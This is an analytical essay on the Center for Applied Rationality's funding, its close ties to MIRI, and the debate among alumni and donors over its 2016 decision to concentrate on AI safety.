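Two of Open Philanthropy's three examples of CFAR's apparent success concerned AI. The third was Wave, a startup that reduces the fees people pay to send money to family abroad. Its founder described CFAR as influential in the company's success. One founder's opinion is weak evidence about what made a company succeed, but the example shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to credit CFAR with good work outside AI.

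The summer fellows programme was the second example, because it seemed to have recruited researchers for MIRI. When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it found the value of this recruitment hard to judge but guessed it might be quite high. By the time it published its reasons, it had finished evaluating MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was "still quite unsure".

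An abstract of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* gives some of the reasons. Technical advisers thought that MIRI's main research agenda had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other directions. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Part of its case for funding CFAR had therefore weakened between awarding the grant and explaining it, and Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for saying so.

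Its third example was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce existential risk, particularly from AI. After talking to CFAR and reading comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist and FLI co-founder, Open Philanthropy concluded that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in FLI's founding.

CFAR (2017) told this story at length in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, a month after the December announcement. Four of FLI's five founders had attended a CFAR workshop or one of the minicamps held before CFAR existed. Victoria Krakovna, a statistics student, went to a minicamp in 2011, then moved to Boston for her PhD and got to know people there whom she had met at the event. Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. That year Krakovna and several friends started a group house in Boston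 called Citadel, and Tallinn and Tegmark met her when they visited it in the autumn.

They founded FLI in March 2014. Krakovna coordinated its volunteers, many of whom worked from Citadel. In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people working on AI safety. The conference led Elon Musk to donate $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. The conference also produced the open letter that Salamon cited in December 2016.

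Tegmark wrote that "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute" (FLI) and that seeing so many talented idealists had given him confidence. But Tallinn, Tegmark and the fifth founder, Anthony Aguirre, had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community FLI would probably not have started in the form it did, though some of the founders would most likely have tried something. She was considering the absence of the whole community, which is a much bigger change than the absence of CFAR alone.

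Jim Babcock, who also lived at Citadel, guessed that without CFAR nobody would have started the house in 2013 and Boston's rationalists would have been much less able to help. If both guesses are right, CFAR made a difference to FLI, mostly by introducing people and encouraging them. This fits poorly with Salamon's argument that AI safety needed better thinking more than extra supporters. FLI's founders got supporters, volunteers and friends from CFAR, but the account gives little evidence that its classes improved their reasoning about AI.

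### Other alumni

The rest of the case studies cover MIRI, a four-person startup called Arbital that was building an online discussion platform, and several individuals. CFAR asked alumni to guess what would have happened to them without it. Some of their answers were:

| Person | What they went on to do | Their guess about life without CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Jessica Taylor | Joined MIRI in August 2015 | Would have joined later, with a 10–50% chance of not joining at all |
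| Scott Garrabrant | Joined MIRI in December 2015 | Most likely joined half a year later, or taken a postdoc |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Joined MIRI in 2015 | About a 30% chance of working at MIRI, instead of 60% |
| Eric Rogstad | Co-founded Arbital | An ordinary software job, giving away 10% of his income |
| Peter McIntyre | Joined 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | More likely than not, finished medical school |
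| Stefan Schubert | Joined the Centre for Effective Altruism | A similar path after a delay of one or two years, or an academic job |

CFAR's techniques figure more in these stories than in FLI's. MIRI had wanted to hire Benya Fallenstein full-time, but she was very hesitant and found it hard to say why. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member, partly by goal factoring. She worked out why the idea of leaving her PhD felt so bad, decided the drawbacks were fixable, and made plans to join MIRI. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, credited her with much of MIRI's turn to technical research and with his own arrival there.

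Soares also estimated that what MIRI's staff had learned from CFAR about working well accounted for 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output. MIRI had six research fellows, so if they were equally productive, this equals about 0.3 to 0.6 of one researcher's output. The estimate excludes recruitment, which Soares thought was important. He believed that if one of his researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team, because a replacement would have been hard to find.

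CFAR sensibly asked what would have happened without its programs, instead of just counting alumni in good jobs. The answers are still guesses, mostly by people who liked CFAR, about what they would have done otherwise. Several of these people were already moving toward AI safety research. Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems before he attended any programs, and Taylor was part of the Bay Area rationality community. CFAR probably got them there sooner. Even six months could matter if AI safety is urgent, but saving that time is a smaller achievement than producing a researcher who would otherwise have done something else.

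CFAR also chose which 13 people to profile, and it chose people whose work bore on existential risk. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records that CFAR counted 909 workshop alumni in July 2017. The 13 chosen cases cannot show how often a workshop changes a career, which Open Philanthropy had wanted to know when it asked how many changes of plan there had been. One of those profiled, Ben Hoffman, found it difficult to separate CFAR's influence from that of its surroundings. He attributed roughly 20 per cent of the changes in his thinking directly to CFAR and another 40 per cent to the wider rationality community.

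The user Unnamed (2017) posted a link to the studies on LessWrong on 10 January. The only commenter was "updating very slightly" towards thinking that CFAR had a large impact, which seems about right.

### The other grants

Open Philanthropy made six more grants to CFAR, four of them for summer camps. The sums are from Open Philanthropy's own list.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | $304,000 over two years | SPARC |
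| May 2017 | $340,000 over two years | European Summer Program on Rationality |
| January 2018 | $1,000,000 over two years | General support |
| January 2018 | $560,000 over two years | SPARC and related activities |
| February 2020 | $375,000 | General support for about one year, as an "exit grant" |
| August 2022 | $700,000 over two years | SPARC |

Together with the July 2016 grant, they add up to $4,314,000. If EuroSPARC counts as a camp, about 47 per cent of the total went to programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers, most of whom could not have done AI safety research until several years later.

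Open Philanthropy had AI in mind when it paid for the camps. When it made its May 2016 grant to SPARC, it was especially interested in making students more aware of effective altruism and the issues effective altruists cared about, including AI risk. It also wanted to spare the volunteer instructors from handling logistics. The instructors included the graduate students Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, whose other work it valued. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* gives a similar reason for funding a two-week programme for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy expected the programme to direct them towards problems it considered important. After the European programme became independent of CFAR, Open Philanthropy gave it a further $510,000 directly.

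Open Philanthropy reported in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had "largely met its milestones" for organisational improvement. It would now apply a harder test, judging CFAR mainly by whether CFAR gave adequate evidence that its programmes led people with outstanding potential into better careers. Open Philanthropy described effective altruism as its primary interest and AI as a particular interest of CFAR's, in much the same words as it had before the December announcement.

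Two years later Open Philanthropy made the exit grant, a kind of grant that gives an organisation time to find other money. It repeated its 2018 description of CFAR but did not explain why it was leaving or report whether CFAR had passed the test. General support ended in 2020, but grants to CFAR for SPARC continued. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* dates the last of these to August 2022, two and a half years after the exit grant.

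Other funders had paid CFAR for work on AI before Open Philanthropy did. In July 2015 FLI recommended a $111,757 grant for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students", according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, and paid it in September. FLI also gave SPARC a three-year grant, worth about $30,000 in each of 2016 and 2017. Under the grant proposal, SPARC would treat AI safety research as "a primary consideration" when students discussed careers, and would hold two classes on AI's effects on society.

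CFAR received several smaller grants after the decision. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that the initiative gave CFAR $100,000 in early 2018 to develop LessWrong 2.0, a new version of the discussion site. The Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations from effective altruists, listed an unrestricted $150,000 grant to CFAR in its *April 2019* report (2019). CFAR was short of money because it had not run a fundraiser in 2018. The fund recommended the same amount again in its *August 2019* report (2019), but a private donor paid it instead.

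The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CFAR $110,000 in August 2019 and $150,000 that November. CFAR's *Official Records* confirms the source of the money but not the amounts. The only recent grants it lists are from this fund, Jaan Tallinn, and MIRI, which paid for programmes aimed at AI safety researchers.

BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had close ties to CFAR. According to his biography on the fund's website, Andrew Critch co-founded both CFAR and BERI, and set up the fund with Tallinn's support. Tallinn had also attended a CFAR workshop. People close to an organisation may know its strengths best, but their grants are weaker evidence of those strengths than grants from strangers would be.

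### Did the money drive the decision?

CFAR already had the July grant when it announced its focus on AI safety, so it did not need the announcement to win the money. The foundation Good Ventures also dates the award to July in its record of the grant, *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016).

Open Philanthropy published its reasons somewhat later. CFAR wrote in its notice that it had "recently" run EuroSPARC, a summer camp, and that "the grant only became public just now", which suggests the late summer or autumn of 2016. Supporters could therefore probably read about CFAR's particular interest in AI risk at least some weeks before Salamon's first post, but only on the funder's website. CFAR's notice mentioned scholarships for "promising effective altruists and similar folk" but not AI.

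CFAR was interested in AI before the Open Philanthropy grant. FLI had paid for the workshop for AI students in 2015, and CFAR had publicly described AI as a partial focus in January 2016. Open Philanthropy could still have influenced how far CFAR pursued that interest.

The best evidence of such an influence is in CFAR's grant proposal, which Open Philanthropy published in redacted form as CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*. After consulting MIRI staff about which improvements to choose, CFAR listed those it would make within six or twelve months, from up-to-date financial reports to automatic name badges. It expected to achieve 80 per cent of them with the grant and about 15 per cent without it. CFAR described its mission as "pointing competent people at important problems" and making those people more skilled, and the document does not mention AI.

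CFAR also said that without a grant, its main focus would be scaling up the workshops, with "significant executive time spent selling workshop seats". This plan matches the expansion Michaud had proposed to donors in December 2015, which makes it more credible, even though applicants have a reason to make the alternative to a grant sound unattractive. The grant made it much easier for CFAR to tell the public that it meant to train a few people for AI safety, because it no longer had to find so many customers.

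The grant may also have encouraged CFAR to put its mission into writing. One milestone was to publish, within a year, "an explicit model of our mission and how we plan to achieve it". CFAR published its new mission statement within that time, but a cause-neutral one would also have met the milestone.

The dates don't show whether CFAR was thinking about the next grant. Salamon had several conversations with Open Philanthropy during its investigation, which Nick Beckstead led. Even if nobody mentioned a change of mission, CFAR could tell that money was going to AI risk, which Open Philanthropy had publicly named as a major priority for 2016. Two of the groups Salamon named in December also suited this funder well. Open Philanthropy had feared that CFAR would not attract researchers and students in machine learning, and its primary interest was in students connected with effective altruism.

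It seems more likely that CFAR and Open Philanthropy chose the same people because they agreed about AI. CFAR had organised a workshop for AI students before Open Philanthropy expressed its worry, and no funder had made Salamon's "rationality geeks" a priority. CFAR also put MIRI first in its January case studies, which was an odd choice if it wanted to please Open Philanthropy, which had written a few months earlier that it now thought much less of recruiting for MIRI.

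Open Philanthropy stopped funding CFAR in 2020, but the funders on CFAR's own list of recent grants (MIRI, Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) are also concerned with existential risk. CFAR has not had to choose a mission without funders of this kind since 2016, so Open Philanthropy's exit does not show what CFAR would do without them.

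## Staff, offices and programmes shared with MIRI

CFAR grew out of MIRI and taught many of its researchers, and in 2015 MIRI paid it to train more. By January 2016, a few readers already suspected that CFAR's real purpose was to recruit for MIRI. They were partly right. MIRI recruited much of its small research team from people CFAR had taught, but the great majority of the people CFAR taught never worked at MIRI.

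### Separate organisations with a common origin

Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008, when it was still the Singularity Institute. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* takes this date from a January 2016 *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn. In Kahn's account of how CFAR began, Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome that problem.

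Galef tells a somewhat different story, in which she heard that some people in Berkeley had money for a nonprofit that would improve human rationality. She doesn't mention AI. Both stories may be true, since someone who learns to think better about everything should also think better about AI. But if a participant learns to reason well and still isn't worried about AI, CFAR has succeeded by Galef's account, while by Kahn's it still has the problem it started with. Kahn was summarising events from five years earlier, so her account is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Salamon's admission that she had mishandled things with the co-founders who came to build a neutral organisation.

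CFAR was legally separate from MIRI from the start, with its own articles of incorporation, written on 18 July 2011, and its own tax exemption as a charity. The timeline dates the exemption to 26 July, only eight days later, so this is more likely the date it took effect than the date it was granted. CFAR did not yet have a settled name, and until May 2012 people called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org".

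The two organisations also shared an office in Berkeley. This is weak evidence of control, because small nonprofits with friends in common often share offices to save money, but it would have made it easy for CFAR's visitors to meet MIRI's staff. In October 2020, when MIRI was considering leaving Berkeley, the CFAR instructor Adam Scholl wrote that CFAR "mostly feels similarly", though the staff had not discussed details.

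### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three people from the effective altruism community who had doubts about MIRI's strategy. They were Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science student who also taught at SPARC; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysics postdoc. MIRI published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript the following January (MIRI 2014).

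In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by asking what MIRI was working on and why. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the safety of AI, so MIRI would have to do it. This meant gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to pay them. He said MIRI would run workshops for researchers and "try to factor out community growth stuff to CFAR as much as possible".

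Muehlhauser added that for most of its existence MIRI had worked on strategy research, community building and rationality training, but that other groups now did these things. He named CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. MIRI had narrowed its own mission to technical research earlier that year.

So MIRI's leaders thought of CFAR as doing a job that had once been theirs, but it is less clear how much say they expected to have in it. To "factor out" a task is to stop doing it yourself, which is different from supervising whoever takes it on. Muehlhauser also mentioned CFAR alongside two organisations that MIRI did not run.

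CFAR came up again much later, in an argument about academics. Karnofsky asked what Yudkowsky thought he could do that very good academics could not. Karnofsky granted that academics rarely choose a problem because it matters most. Both men called the willingness to do so "cause neutrality". Yudkowsky thought academics lacked about five other things as well. The one he could name was the habit of attacking your own ideas, as people in computer security do when they invent a code and then try to break it. He said that people who proposed designs for friendly AI, MIRI's term for AI whose goals are safe for humanity, almost never asked how their designs might fail.

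Karnofsky suspected that these other faults would disappear once able people took the subject seriously. His advice was to "solve the cause neutrality thing, get people interested in friendly AI". Yudkowsky answered, "That kind of is the whole CFAR strategy, but generalized somewhat beyond cause neutrality."

In its appeals to donors, CFAR used the phrase to mean that it would teach people without favouring any cause. Here, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky used it to describe a trait in the people taught, and both assumed that people with more of it would be more likely to work on AI. An organisation could be neutral in the first sense and still expect to produce AI researchers by spreading neutrality in the second. This probably explains how CFAR's staff before 2016 could sincerely promise not to push AI on anyone while also hoping that clear thinking would lead people to it.

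That said, the exchange is thin evidence of what CFAR itself intended:

  - Salamon was not there, and nobody else took part on CFAR's behalf. Yudkowsky was describing another organisation's strategy, in passing, and with a "kind of".

  - He may have meant only the first half of Karnofsky's advice. His qualification about going beyond cause neutrality suggests that he was thinking of skills CFAR could teach, more than of getting people interested in AI.

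  - MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, length and privacy, so his exact words may have been different.

  - None of the twelve disagreements in the summary is about CFAR. The participants either agreed about its role or did not think it important enough to argue over.

MIRI made this public when it published the transcript, about two weeks after CFAR had told donors that it wanted to produce people who could deal with the important problems, whatever those were. A donor could have read both and asked how they were related.

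In the 2013 argument about academics, Karnofsky thought AI safety mostly needed good people to become interested. Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought it needed people with better habits of thought, and that becoming interested would not give people those habits. The transcript shows that he found this view hard to defend against friendly critics. The disagreement bears on the 2016 decision because Salamon took Yudkowsky's side that year, writing that poor collective epistemology held AI safety back more than a lack of supporters did.

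Amodei objected that the reasoning was circular. All of Yudkowsky's examples of bad thinking came from friendly AI, a field hardly anyone worked in, and Amodei asked for one from another field. Yudkowsky replied only that computer security people train hard in self-criticism, which wasn't what Amodei had asked for. Steinhardt complained that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with things he found obvious. Yudkowsky could see why it looked that way from outside.

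A training organisation close to MIRI would have to worry about Steinhardt's complaint. If MIRI's researchers decide who thinks well about AI, CFAR may select people who agree with MIRI while believing it is selecting good thinkers. Salamon's later promise to introduce participants to skilled thinkers with all sorts of views partly addressed this concern, as did the fact that Steinhardt, who disagreed with Yudkowsky for most of that afternoon, taught at SPARC.

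Yudkowsky named one person, Benya Fallenstein, who might be acquiring the skills he had in mind. She had spent many weeks working on MIRI's problems, and he said he would believe in her ability when he saw it. She had attended a CFAR workshop three months before.

### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

The clearest case of CFAR recruiting for MIRI was a three-week course that MIRI hired it to run in the Bay Area from 7 to 26 July 2015. CFAR described its purpose as "identifying and developing promising math research talent" that might be useful for AI safety research.

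The organisers admitted the course was a last-minute idea. Salamon advertised it on 28 April, ten weeks before it began, and one reader thought this was too late because most people would already have summer plans. Applicants had an admissions interview. The organisers looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites, and would go ahead only if they found at least 14 good participants. The course was free for those invited, and the organisers offered help with travel to anyone in exceptional financial need.

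CFAR had to write a lot of new material for the three-week course rather than just extend its usual workshop, and its instructors had to learn new skills to teach it. The participants were trying to model how minds work and "stubbornly insisted" on understanding what CFAR was trying to convey in the same terms. Later editions combined CFAR's introductory and more advanced techniques with practice in technical research. The announcement of the 2018 course, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, advertised time with MIRI's researchers and with 20 to 24 other participants.

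To prepare, CFAR held two short workshops for its alumni in its office. The first lasted a day and was about applying the style of thinking in Yudkowsky's Sequences to everyday life and to hard problems such as existential risk. The second lasted two days and was about using it to analyse AI risk. Participants paid for their own meals, so CFAR's only expense was staff time.

#### Who paid

MIRI covered the running costs of the summer course and paid CFAR another $85,000 for the time its staff spent preparing and teaching it. MIRI and Cisco also covered the costs of that year's SPARC, though not the time CFAR put into it.

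MIRI's fee was about 18 per cent of CFAR's 2015 running costs. It was nearly as much as three ordinary workshops brought in, at about $31,000 each before staff pay. MIRI was therefore an important customer, but CFAR could have survived without it.

CFAR cut back its standard workshops in 2015, partly because of the summer course. As a result, the workshops' surplus was about $107,000 lower than the year before, and MIRI's fee made up about four-fifths of the loss. CFAR spent less of the year teaching whoever could pay and more of it teaching people who might do AI safety research. The Open Philanthropy grant let CFAR make the same change on a larger scale a year later.

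#### Whom MIRI hired

Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called the course "a resounding success" and said it had "led directly to multiple MIRI hires", but did not say how many. CFAR's case studies from January 2017 name one full-time researcher who came through the course, Scott Garrabrant, and one research associate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A third participant, Eric Bruylant, met a founder of Arbital while in the area for the course and joined that company the next year. Arbital was Yudkowsky's idea but was not part of MIRI.

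Garrabrant had a year of graduate school left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the course he chose MIRI, finished his PhD in five months and started work in December. Benson-Tilsen had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute anything, but the course persuaded him that he didn't have to wait for permission.

CFAR's other workshops also brought researchers to MIRI. The people in this table are those whose paths CFAR described:

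| Researcher | Earlier connection | CFAR event | Work at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick LaVictoire | Knew people in MIRI's community | Workshop, 2012 | Research fellow |
| Benya Fallenstein | Had worked with MIRI while at the University of Vienna | Workshop, July 2013 | Led research on agent foundations |
| Jessica Taylor | Hoped to help AI safety from a job at Google | Workshop, January 2015 | Led research on machine learning |
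| Scott Garrabrant | Had made progress on some of MIRI's problems | Summer fellows, 2015 | Mainly responsible for logical induction |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Was interested in AI safety | Summer fellows, 2015 | Research associate |

People who had attended CFAR workshops led both of MIRI's research agendas at the time, one on machine learning and one on agent foundations, which concerns how an ideal reasoner would think and decide. Soares thought MIRI's most important result in five years was Garrabrant's work on logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

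A company's recruiters usually have to find strangers and then persuade them to take the job. Judging by the second column, CFAR did little to find the people in these cases but a good deal to persuade them, often by helping them work out what was stopping them.

#### What CFAR learned from it

At the start of 2015, CFAR's participants liked its workshops and there was some evidence that they benefited, but CFAR wanted to show that it could affect the world. Its main goal for the year was a "minimum strategic product", its term for a programme that could sometimes improve people enough that they took up important work that was short of talented people.

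CFAR's staff devised a score for how strategically useful a participant was before and after a workshop, and began to track it. They soon found it unwieldy and awkward to use on people. Then MIRI offered the summer course, and CFAR "mostly dropped" the other goals it had announced for the year. At the end of December, CFAR admitted that it had not measured whether it had met two of them.

A hire is much easier to count than an improvement in someone's thinking, and it reflects MIRI's judgement of the person as well as CFAR's. I doubt any other kind of client could have given CFAR such quick and flattering evidence that its teaching mattered. CFAR's staff wrote that this was a project they "could just actually see mattered", and that having something real at stake gave them drive and made them more willing to change their minds. They also believed that trying to train AI researchers had improved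 their understanding of rationality.

MIRI's hiring showed CFAR only which people MIRI wanted. Whether those people reduced the risk from AI depended on the quality of MIRI's research, and Open Philanthropy had become more doubtful about that by the time it explained its grant.

CFAR planned a second summer course for 2016, and it evidently took place, since *AI Summer Fellows Program*, the announcement of a two-week course in September 2017, mentions that the MIRI programme "ran the past two years". CFAR had by then dropped MIRI's name from the title, but the 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, restored it. Staff of both organisations ran the 2019 course together, as they did the newer AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops.

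### AI workshops for other people

Not all of CFAR's work on AI before December 2016 was for MIRI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave CFAR a grant for a workshop for promising AI students. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* leaves open whether this workshop was the same as the summer fellows course. The two were almost certainly different, because FLI paid the grant in September 2015, after the course had ended, and CFAR listed them separately among its plans for 2016.

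CFAR also had two events, "CFAR for ML Researchers" and "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy", which a reader asked about in December 2016. The first may well have been the workshop that FLI paid for, since the audience and planned year match. Its title suggests that it was for machine learning researchers rather than the mathematicians MIRI wanted. In 2013 Karnofsky had urged MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI, and at least one CFAR programme now did something like that. The second title suggests an event for people deciding what the field should do, who might never join a research group.

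CFAR hoped to do more of this. At the end of 2015 it said it was talking to other organisations about workshops that would fill their shortages of talent. It had already run a small training session for an unnamed company, charging only enough to cover its costs because it wanted to learn how to adapt its material to a workplace.

### A teaching organisation or a recruiting arm?

Several facts support the view that CFAR was independent of MIRI. CFAR had 909 workshop alumni by July 2017, while MIRI had six research fellows that January, so the ordinary workshops would have been a very roundabout way to staff MIRI. MIRI paid for less than a fifth of CFAR's operations in 2015, as a client buying a particular course. CFAR also had other clients and was a separate legal entity, and two of its founders had joined to create something neutral.

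The best evidence against CFAR's independence is that it gave up most of its stated goals for a year when MIRI asked it to run a course to find researchers. An independent school may take on a contract, but it doesn't usually change its mission because of one. Yudkowsky's remarks in 2013 also show that MIRI expected CFAR to enlarge the community MIRI hired from, and Salamon had worked for MIRI.

CFAR reported that most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop, but this is a less important connection. Some attended before they were hired, which looks like recruitment. Others may have attended afterwards as ordinary staff training, and Soares valued CFAR partly because it helped his existing staff work better together.

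One CFAR programme existed to recruit for MIRI, and MIRI paid properly for it. Most of CFAR's other work was teaching, which sometimes benefited MIRI. Former employees have since described the years after 2015 in much the same way. The few people recruited through CFAR made up most of MIRI's research team, but well under 1 per cent of the people CFAR had taught. Someone at MIRI could therefore reasonably see CFAR as its main source of researchers, even though a participant at an ordinary workshop might hardly notice that MIRI existed.

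These ties foreshadowed much of CFAR's December 2016 decision to focus on AI safety. By the end of 2015, CFAR had already tried training a few carefully chosen people for AI safety, liked the results better than those of its general workshops, and planned to do it again. The belief that better thinking was what the field lacked went back at least to Yudkowsky's argument with Karnofsky.

In the spring of 2015, one of the organisers of the summer course for MIRI told a prospective applicant that it could not have happened a year earlier. AI risk had since become more respectable, and running a programme for MIRI now did less damage to CFAR's branding and broad appeal. CFAR had evidently been keeping some distance from MIRI to protect its image, as well as out of any principle of neutrality. It had much less reason to do so by December 2016, when Salamon could cite President Obama and *The Economist*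 on AI risk.

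## How alumni, donors and outsiders reacted

Much of the public argument about CFAR's new focus took place in LessWrong comments, which cannot measure opinion among CFAR's alumni. People who felt strongly or read LessWrong every day were more likely to comment than someone who had attended one workshop in 2013. There were also few commenters compared with CFAR's hundreds of workshop alumni. An early copy of the thread under Salamon's first post, which runs to 5 December 2016, has 40 comments from 20 accounts, including her own.

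Most of those 40 comments weren't about the merits of the decision. Twelve were about whether rationalists needed a leader, ten followed from Vance's suggestion about practising hypotheses, and seven discussed the name "Brier boosting". Most of the argument about cause neutrality came later, in the same thread and under Salamon's third post.

The comments are useful mainly for their arguments. Several critics thought AI safety was important and wanted CFAR to keep working on it, but they disagreed with Salamon about whether the organisation that taught general rationality should also have AI safety as its stated aim.

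### Support for the decision

Academian, who had objected to the name "Brier boosting", supported the new focus "whole-heartedly". He thought CFAR had already created a lot of value without concentrating on AI, and that it was time to trade some of its breadth for "more direct impact on saving the world". Another reader was very happy with the post because it raised collective thinking and a change of focus, which the reader had wanted to discuss on LessWrong but hadn't had the confidence to.

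Academian may have been Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders. He did not give his real name in the thread, and the main clue is his remark that he designed the Credence Game. If he was Critch, one of the warmest early endorsements came from a founder and is weak evidence of how outsiders reacted.

Other people were glad mainly that CFAR had been open about its aims. In a comment on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, one reader felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR would take integrity and honour seriously and be transparent about its goals. Another person, who did not think AI safety was important, disliked the goals but was happy that CFAR had been explicit about them. The reader's relief suggests an earlier worry, and at least one donor had already been giving less because CFAR seemed to favour some causes while calling itself neutral.

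A few readers took the same openness as a confession. One asked whether CFAR was admitting that it could not effectively help people with any problem except AI safety. Another suggested that AI safety had been "their endgame all along", and that CFAR could admit this now that it had built up a base of people who liked it. But CFAR had made its partial focus on AI public in January, which it probably would not have done if it had been hiding that aim until it had enough supporters.

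### Participants who wanted distance from MIRI

One recent participant thought CFAR still needed to keep its distance from MIRI, though CFAR may have thought otherwise by December 2016. This person had really enjoyed the workshop in May, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", given the staff and office space they shared. The participant fully supported rationality as a project but was "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's work on AI. They still followed that work because it was interesting and many smart people believed in it, and they were "prepared to be convinced".

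The participant also worried about embarrassment. AI safety had a huge image problem in their social circle, which made them barely comfortable being associated even with rationality. They most feared the reaction "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

Salamon had heard from several AI safety supporters who feared that an explicit focus would put such people off. The May participant's comment is better evidence than those fears because the participant was describing their own reasons for coming, not guessing at someone else's. But it is only one case and doesn't show how many others would have stayed away.

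Another reader asked whether the new focus would make it harder for CFAR to draw people to the San Francisco Bay Area, a role they summed up as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk). One person replied that this would be fine, and arguably an improvement, if CFAR selected those who did come more strictly for their relevance to AI safety. Another doubted that CFAR had drawn so many people, having noticed that many at the San Francisco meetup had no connection with it, and thought that the community's growth was now a lower priority than existential risk.

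Stricter selection makes sense if CFAR already knows who will be useful. But it works badly for people like the May participant, an open-minded sceptic who might have become interested in AI safety after meeting people who worked on it. Selecting for commitment to the cause excludes such people, along with anyone who might have persuaded CFAR's staff that they were wrong.

However, the ties between CFAR and MIRI existed whether or not CFAR put AI safety in its mission. Someone who would attend only if the two were separate was better off knowing how closely they worked together. Part of the harm the critics predicted would therefore come from telling people something they would have wanted to know.

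### Would CFAR discover worse methods?

The longest criticism of the decision came from a lawyer who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps, worked on homelessness and donated to universal income experiments. The lawyer wanted CFAR to be neutral mainly to protect "the integrity of the young and still-evolving methods of rationality".

The lawyer gave two ways a focus on AI could damage those methods. The first was bias. If CFAR officially held that AI risk was the most important cause, and its staff worked with people in that field all day and socialised with rationalists who mostly agreed, they would be strongly tempted to look for and teach only ways of reasoning that supported that position. CFAR might then fail to change its mind when the evidence changed. Even worse, in the lawyer's view, its students would learn the best tools that pointed towards AI rather than the best tools available.

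The second danger could arise without bias, because people who give AI top priority may think alike in certain ways. A group made up of them can discover only what such people would notice, "even if you somehow maintain perfect intellectual honesty". Salamon's promises to share all relevant information and to introduce students to thinkers of every view could reduce the first danger, but they would do less about the second, because students can't ask for a technique that nobody there has thought of.

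An exchange elsewhere in the thread shows how hard it might be to notice such a bias in oneself. One commenter could easily imagine AI researchers refusing to believe in the danger because believing in it would mean that perhaps they should stop their own work. This commenter, who knew a lot of mathematics, had never heard a graduate student or professor of mathematics wonder how much of pure mathematics was useless and overfunded, and thought the subject might be unthinkable among them. The commenter argued that AI researchers needed training in noticing such things. The other person could just as easily imagine an AI safety researcher exaggerating the danger, since otherwise that researcher would be "a nobody working on a non-problem".

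Both explanations are easy to offer, and neither shows who is right about AI. But if working on a subject can make some doubts unthinkable, this could happen to CFAR's staff too, and they would have fewer participants from other fields to point it out.

The best answer to the lawyer was that rationality also improves when people specialise. One LessWrong user, who had talked to Salamon about her reasons, guessed that CFAR had found it hard to develop a course in forming true beliefs because most people don't need much of it in their lives. They can exercise more, for example, without learning probability theory. But people trying to work out what an AI might look like before anybody has built one have to sift through poor evidence all day, so they soon find out if a technique doesn't help. CFAR's staff had reported something similar after the summer course for MIRI.

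One reader proposed a thought experiment to settle the matter. Two copies of CFAR would start with the same team, one devoted to rationality for its own sake and the other to AI safety. They would work for two years without sharing anything, and then each would write a curriculum for the other. The reader compared this to an ideological Turing test, in which people try to state their opponents' views so well that a judge can't tell them from actual believers.

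If the general team wrote the better AI curriculum, CFAR would serve AI safety best by not concentrating on it. If the AI team wrote the better general rationality curriculum, the lawyer would be wrong that focusing on AI stunts CFAR's methods. Each team might also do best at its own subject, which would suggest having both teams. The reader asked Salamon which result she expected, but left aside differences in funding and administration, which mattered a good deal to an organisation of CFAR's size.

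### How would anyone know if it was working?

The lawyer also objected that people working on AI risk get very little feedback. People working on global warming, and the public, can check the average temperature. Someone who spends ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead knows they are not doing a good job. With AI risk, only technical experts could judge whether there had been progress. If CFAR meant to train the best of those experts and become a source of wisdom to them, the lawyer asked, how many would "retain the capacity to accuse you of failure?"

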